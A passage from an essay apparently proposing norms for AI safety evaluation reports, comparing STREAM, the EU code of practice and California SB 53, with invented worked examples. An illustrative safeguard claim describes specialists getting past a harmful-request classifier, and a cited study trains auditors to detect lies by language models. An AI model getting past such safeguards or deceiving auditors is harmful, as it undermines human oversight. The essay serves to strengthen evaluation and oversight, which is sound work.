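With a power of 80% and the usual $\alpha$ of 5%, the 44% positive share in Registered Reports means that about half of the hypotheses were true, which is believable. But even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of studies would succeed at that power. Ordinary papers could reach 96% honestly only with a power of at least 96%, far above what most psychology studies have. Riskier hypotheses may explain the low figure for Registered Reports, but they can't explain the 96%. Some of the ordinary studies' failures must have gone unpublished or been turned into successes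 during the analysis.

Clinical trials have a weaker version of the same rule. Researchers register a trial in a public database beforehand and name its primary outcome, the one measure they will use to judge the treatment, but nobody promises to publish the result. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did.

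Registration began everywhere at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes. Standard heart treatment had improved, so new drugs had less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hadn't changed, and industry funding made no difference to the results.

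Registration may work partly by preventing researchers from choosing their main measure after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the 57% from before 2000. This doesn't prove that researchers switched measures in the earlier trials, but it shows how much that freedom could raise the reported success rate. Developers of AI detectors have the same freedom when they choose which measure to report.

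### Machine learning's own checklists

Machine learning has mostly copied the checklist from other fields. In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a list of 32 questions for scientific papers that use machine learning. REFORMS asks authors to show that their training and test data are separate and that every feature would be available when the model is used. Honest answers would have revealed many of the leaks that Kapoor and Narayanan had found earlier. There seems to be no before-and-after study of papers that used the checklist.

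One measurable change at the conferences is that more papers share code. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share their code. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from just under half in 2018 to about three quarters. Because the checklist and the policy arrived together, nobody can say which did more. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, found that the number of NeurIPS papers mentioning the code-sharing site GitHub kept rising from 2019 to 2024, but they treat this only as a rough guide. The conference also now accepts more papers, and many still don't mention any code.

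Shared code makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make a result correct. Authors must answer the questions on the NeurIPS checklist, but they may answer "no" and give a reason.

Preregistration has barely been tried in AI research. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, AI conferences and journals don't require authors to register their experiments beforehand. NeurIPS held workshops for preregistered research in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions. In other fields, researchers who have preregistered studies generally recommend it, though they also report more stress and longer projects.

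### Which features of a rule matter?

Timing seems to matter most. The two rules that applied before the results were known coincided with drops of about 50 percentage points in positive findings. With STARD, papers reported one or two more checklist items, and study design didn't visibly change. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has measured STARD's effect on reported accuracies, and the larger drops may also have other causes.

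Enforcement also matters. The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* required authors to deposit their data, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a 2006 study that found archive entries for only 68 of the 266 articles that should have had one. The study's researchers could reproduce the results of just 14 of 62 articles. At *Radiology*, authors complied best where an editor could easily check.

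Registration would be easier to cheat on in AI detection than in medicine. A heart trial takes years and involves thousands of patients, so researchers can hardly run it in secret first. A developer can test a detector on a public benchmark in minutes, register a plan that matches the result, and then rerun the test. To prevent this, somebody else would have to hold the test data until the developer had committed to a detector, a threshold and a performance measure. That person would also have to choose data that resemble what users submit, because a registered plan can still specify an easy test.

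## What should a safety evaluation report state?

A safety evaluation report should let readers judge how a model or safeguard will perform in use, and leave the developer little room to get a flattering result through choice or luck. Each of the eight norms below counters a flaw that inflates published detector accuracies.

1. Name the population tested and the population claimed. Workado's 98.3% came from academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. A safety report has the same problem if contractors wrote the test requests and the claim is about real attackers.
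2. Give error rates at the threshold in use, with confidence intervals and the expected base rate. Users can't work out from an AUROC or a single accuracy how many flags will be right.
3. Show a strong simple baseline. If a search for double spaces is 99% accurate, a detector's 99% means little. In a test of dangerous abilities, the baseline is what people could do without the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, similarly recommends measuring how much a model changes a credible route to harm.
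4. Test on data from a later date and another source. Detectors often fail on new AI models and unfamiliar collections, and a language model can behave well in scenarios like those it trained on and badly in others.
5. Count all tries and all excluded items. Developers can raise a score by picking the best of many versions or leaving out awkward files.
6. Fix the decisive result in advance. A developer who decides afterwards which score counts as dangerous can explain away an alarming one.
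7. Let outsiders hold the test. Developers who have the questions can tune a system to them, even without meaning to.
8. Date the claim and update it from deployment. Users, attackers and AI models all change, so an accurate figure can be wrong a few months later.

The developer can meet several of these norms by reporting facts it already has, without running new experiments. Oh's *Position* paper makes the same point about state-of-the-art claims.

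### "98% accurate", in full

Suppose a vendor advertises its detector as "98% accurate". A complete version of the claim might read as follows. All the figures are invented.

> At its default threshold, version 3 of the detector wrongly flagged 40 of 4,000 essays that students at four universities wrote before ChatGPT's release (1.0%; 95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.4%). Among the 600 essays by second-language writers, the rate was 2.0% (1.0% to 3.5%). It also wrongly flagged three of 200 essays that students wrote under supervision in September 2026 (1.5%; 0.3% to 4.3%). The detector caught 3,880 of 4,000 AI-written essays (97%), including 99% of those from AI models in its training data and 94% of those from models that came out later. It flagged 60% of 500 student drafts that a chatbot had polished, which the company counts as neither human nor AI. If 10% of submitted essays are AI-written,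 about 92% of flags will be right. If 2% are, about 66% will be. A standard RoBERTa classifier with the same training data caught 91% of the AI-written essays at the same false positive rate. The company tried 12 versions of its detector and set the threshold on other essays, then ran only this version on the test. The results exclude 37 essays of fewer than 300 words, which the detector can't score. University staff chose the essays and ran the test in October 2026. The company will repeat it by April 2027, or sooner if it changes the detector.

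The slogan and the full version describe the same main test. With equal numbers of human and AI essays, a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 1% give an accuracy of 98%. But a university can use the full version to estimate its own error rates. If 40% of its students write in a second language, it should expect a false positive rate of about 1.3% instead of 1.0%. It can also see that the detector is unsuitable if the university's rules let students polish their essays with a chatbot.

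An advertisement could fairly shorten this to "wrongly flags about 1 in 100 older student essays; catches 94% of essays from newer AI models (October 2026)", with a link to the rest.

### "Blocks 99% of harmful requests", in full

A report that makes a claim about a safeguard should also state how often attackers get past it when they can try repeatedly, and how many harmful requests the model refuses without it, since the model may refuse many on its own.

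> The classifier blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful biology requests that the company's contractors wrote (99%; 95% confidence interval 98.2% to 99.5%). The company excluded another 12 of the contractors' requests because reviewers disagreed about whether they were harmful. Counting all 12 as missed would lower the 99% to 98%. With the classifier switched off, the model refused 930 of the 1,000. After the classifier's training had ended, an outside institute wrote another 500 requests and didn't show them to the company. The classifier blocked 455 (91%; 88% to 93%). Outside specialists made 20 attempts to get past the classifier, with up to 40 hours for each, and seven succeeded (35%; 15% to 59%). Before the tests, the company had told the institute that it would delay the release if at least half succeeded. The classifier also blocked 200 of 200,000 harmless requests from real traffic in October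 2026 (0.10%; 0.09% to 0.11%). The company estimates that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 requests is harmful, which means that between 1% and 8% of blocks will be of harmful requests. These results are for version 2 of the classifier. The company will repeat the tests every three months and after any serious incident.

The classifier misses 1% of the contractors' requests but 9% of the institute's, so anyone who relied on the 99% would expect far too few misses. The 99% also overstates how much the classifier improves on the baseline. Without the classifier, 70 of the contractors' requests would have got an answer, and with it at most ten would. The classifier therefore prevented between 60 and 70 answers, although it caught 990 requests.

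The invented company passed its own test, but not convincingly, because its limit was half of the attempts and the confidence interval runs up to 59%. If 17 of 50 attempts had succeeded, the share would have been almost the same, but the whole interval, about 21% to 49%, would have been below the limit. A stricter rule would require the top of the interval, not just the result, to be below the limit.

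### What existing rules require

The most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is voluntary. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum version for partial credit and usually a stricter one for full credit. For example, a developer gets partial credit for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges that would provide this evidence and state whether it set them before running the test.

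Other criteria cover the number of questions, the safeguards active during the test, comparisons with human experts, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM applies only to question-and-answer benchmarks and similar tests, so it doesn't cover attacks on safeguards. It also covers only the quality of the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed".

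STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty but generally lets the developer choose which one. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a model takes a test of $n$ questions $k$ times. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be how much its chance of success varies from question to question, and $\sigma_r^2$ how much its result on one question varies from run to run, on average. The standard error of its score is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk}}$$

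Repeating the test reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs. If a model gets the same 23 of 33 questions right on every run, it scores 70% each time, and a confidence interval based only on variation between runs has zero width. But if the 33 questions are a sample of the questions the testers could have asked on the topic, the standard error is about eight percentage points, however many times the model takes the test.

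NIST, the American standards agency, warns in *New Report* that common ways of reporting benchmarks may confuse different notions of performance and misstate uncertainty. The guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends explicit statistical models, which can separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft of broader guidance that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Developers do not have to follow either document. NAAIMES (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, also gives advice on evaluations but does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, so neither it nor STREAM covers a claim like "blocks 99% of harmful requests".

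The EU's rules go further. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive because regulators will assume that those following the code comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

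A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, although the office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company supplies an interim report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how the company ran and scored the tests, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. It must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, and serious incidents or near misses can require an earlier update.

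The code also requires evaluations to be rigorous. Its examples of how to show this include using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, and documenting how the test differs from real use. These are only examples, so a company could satisfy the code without reporting a base rate or testing on data from a later date.

The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary, which companies must publish "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can remove commercially sensitive information from the summary.

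California's law requires less detail but more public disclosure. *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, applies its fuller reporting duties to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can meet this duty. The law doesn't require error rates, confidence intervals or baselines.

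The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban resembles the Workado order's demand for "competent and reliable evidence", but it applies to every developer of such models. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the original for five years. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch". According to another Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law only requires developers to report how far outsiders took part.

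| Norm | STREAM | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations tested and claimed | Yes | Partly | No |
| Error rates, intervals and base rate | Partly | Partly | No |
| Strong simple baseline | Partly | Partly | No |
| Later data from another source | No | Partly | No |
| All tries and exclusions | Partly | Partly | No |
| Decisive result fixed in advance | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Outsiders hold the test | No | Partly | No |
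| Dated claim with updates | Partly | Yes | Partly |

"Partly" covers a wide range of provisions. For example, STREAM gives developers credit for disclosing whether they fixed the decisive result in advance, the EU code requires measurable risk levels, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds. None of the three requires a developer to commit publicly to a particular test score.

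### How complete are actual system cards?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. It covered the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. All three predate STREAM. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria the reports met at least partially.

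| Report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partially met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported evaluations | 5 of 19 |

By combining the best practice from all three reports, a developer could have fully met eight of 23 criteria and partially met another eight. Under STREAM's scoring, which gives half a point for partial compliance, that is 12 out of 23, or 52%. None of the reports met the other seven criteria even partially. Among other things, they didn't give sample questions or full details of how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, and they didn't say what concrete results would have changed the conclusion.

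One of the omissions could have misled readers about how fast models were improving. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. They recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report was published, so OpenAI couldn't have followed their advice. But it could have warned that the easier version might not reveal a difference between the models.

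Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. A reader of the original report would have seen steady improvement without learning that the model had reached expert level on these tests. The added baseline is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

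Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. Their results are now old, and nobody seems to have published a similar audit of the system cards from autumn 2026, which are longer and may be more complete.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set risk thresholds, against established risk management practices. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. This weakens the norm of specifying in advance which result would be decisive, since a company commits to very little when its system card follows a vague framework.

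### Can developers disclose this safely?

Publishing test questions about biological weapons could help people build them. It could also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Both concerns are serious, but they apply much less to the test's results. Error rates, sample sizes, exclusions and dates rarely reveal how to make a weapon.

Developers can share details that really are dangerous in confidence. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out sensitive information if it gives that information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms the relevant facts in the report. The essay *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends sharing evaluations privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators, and perhaps publishing a small, roughly random subset with transcripts.

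The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. Developers would publish public benchmark results and study limitations, share detailed methods within trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities and private datasets confidential. But the tier for some items, including the main findings, may depend on the result. If developers publish reassuring findings and keep alarming ones within trusted networks, public reports will make models look safer than they are. Developers could reduce this bias by announcing before each test which facts they will publish whatever the result, and by disclosing how many results they have withheld and who has seen them.

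### Is outside testing worth the delay?

The EU code gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time for most evaluations. That is about half the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which were about two months apart. Outside testers can learn trade secrets or leak a model, and they may be hard to find. The code therefore lets a company go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but the company must take the extra uncertainty into account.

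Outsiders can help without running every test. They can write a private set of questions, put them to a finished version of the model and return only the results. The company must not record the questions, or it could train on them. The EU code therefore bars companies from storing or analysing outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. NIST has started a programme of this kind using data that developers haven't seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will initially focus on models that interpret images as well as text.

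How much access outsiders need depends on the question they are trying to answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They used small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditor's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of a model's internal activity it could read.

| Audit | What helped most |
|---|---|
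| Measuring whether a model treats two groups differently | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detecting a developer that substitutes the model's answer to another input | Access to internal activity |
| Detecting lies by four language models | Access to one internal layer |

A company could protect its secrets by offering more queries instead of deeper access when an audit measures unequal treatment. That wouldn't work as well for detecting whether the company is manipulating the audit. When the auditor had to detect kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, more access didn't always help, but a larger auditor did. The first two audits used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not apply to large commercial models. Other audit methods might also need fewer resources.

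The outside inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how little outsiders may be able to check. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues add that the breach didn't have to be reported under SB 53, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

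Even when outside evaluators choose their own methods, the developer may decide how to present the findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's outside evaluators worked independently, but that company experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. A system card should therefore state both who ran the tests and who wrote the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, because a company's staff know its systems better. That is a good reason to publish both assessments and note any disagreement between them.

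### Rare harms and empty checklists

No test of practical size can measure how often a model would cause a catastrophe. A report can still use the rule of three to state the highest rate the test can't rule out. It can also count near misses and less serious versions of the same behaviour. For the remaining risk, the developer has to rely on an argument. The report should separate the steps of that argument supported by measurements from those that depend on judgment. Otherwise readers may mistake a precise test result for an equally precise estimate of the risk.

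A company can also complete every item on a checklist without being candid. The medical experience with STARD suggests that authors comply best where an editor can easily check. Counts and random samples are harder to fake than general assurances, provided someone else draws the samples or can check how the company drew them. But five samples, the EU code's minimum, may be too few to reveal a problem. If a software fault ruined 10% of a test's transcripts, the chance that at least one of $m$ random samples would contain it is

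$$1 - 0.9^m$$

The chance is 41% with five samples and 96% with 30. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public has no such right.

Penalties for misleading statements also guard against empty compliance. They work better when claims are specific, because a regulator can disprove "blocked 455 of 500 requests" more easily than "our safeguards are robust."

### Which norms should come first?

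Nobody has tested these eight norms on safety evaluation reports, so any ranking is a judgment. The norms listed first are those judged to bring the most benefit for the effort they require.

| Rank | Norm | Likely benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the decisive result in advance | High | Low |
| 2 | Give error rates, intervals and base rate | High | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Use later data from another source | High | Moderate |
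| 4 | Let outsiders hold the test | High | High |
| 5 | Name the populations tested and claimed | Moderate | Very low |
| 6 | Count all tries and exclusions | Moderate | Low |
| 7 | Date the claim and update it | Moderate to high | High and continuing |
| 8 | Show a strong simple baseline | Varies | Low to moderate |

Stating in advance which result would be decisive comes first because, in medicine and psychology, rules that applied before the results were known coincided with much larger changes than reporting checklists did. A developer can do this by sending one page to an outside body before the test. If outsiders also held the test questions, the developer could not secretly run the test beforehand.

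Error rates rank second because developers usually have the counts already. The base rate is harder to estimate because someone has to label real traffic, but even a wide range helps. In the invented safeguard claim, the estimated base rate spanned a tenfold range, and most blocks would be wrong anywhere in that range.

Testing on new data would probably expose more inflation than any other norm, judging by how much deepfake detectors' accuracy fell on material from social media. It ranks third only because someone has to collect and label the data. Outside testing could do even more because it also prevents tuning on the test, but it costs more and few people are qualified to do it. A company could start by having outsiders run only the few tests it uses to decide whether to release a model.

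Naming the populations takes almost no effort, but it doesn't make anyone choose a better test. Counting tries is almost as easy, though outsiders can rarely check the count unless they hold the test. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point out that most AI experiments, unlike clinical trials, don't need volunteers, so researchers can easily use large samples. Regular updates take more work because the company has to keep monitoring and labelling real use, but they become more valuable the longer a model stays in service.

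A strong baseline ranks last because its value varies most. It can be essential in an ability test, as the Gemini example shows, but adds little when counting how often a model misbehaves. For a company that sells detectors, it would rank near the top, since an ordinary classifier may work as well as the product.
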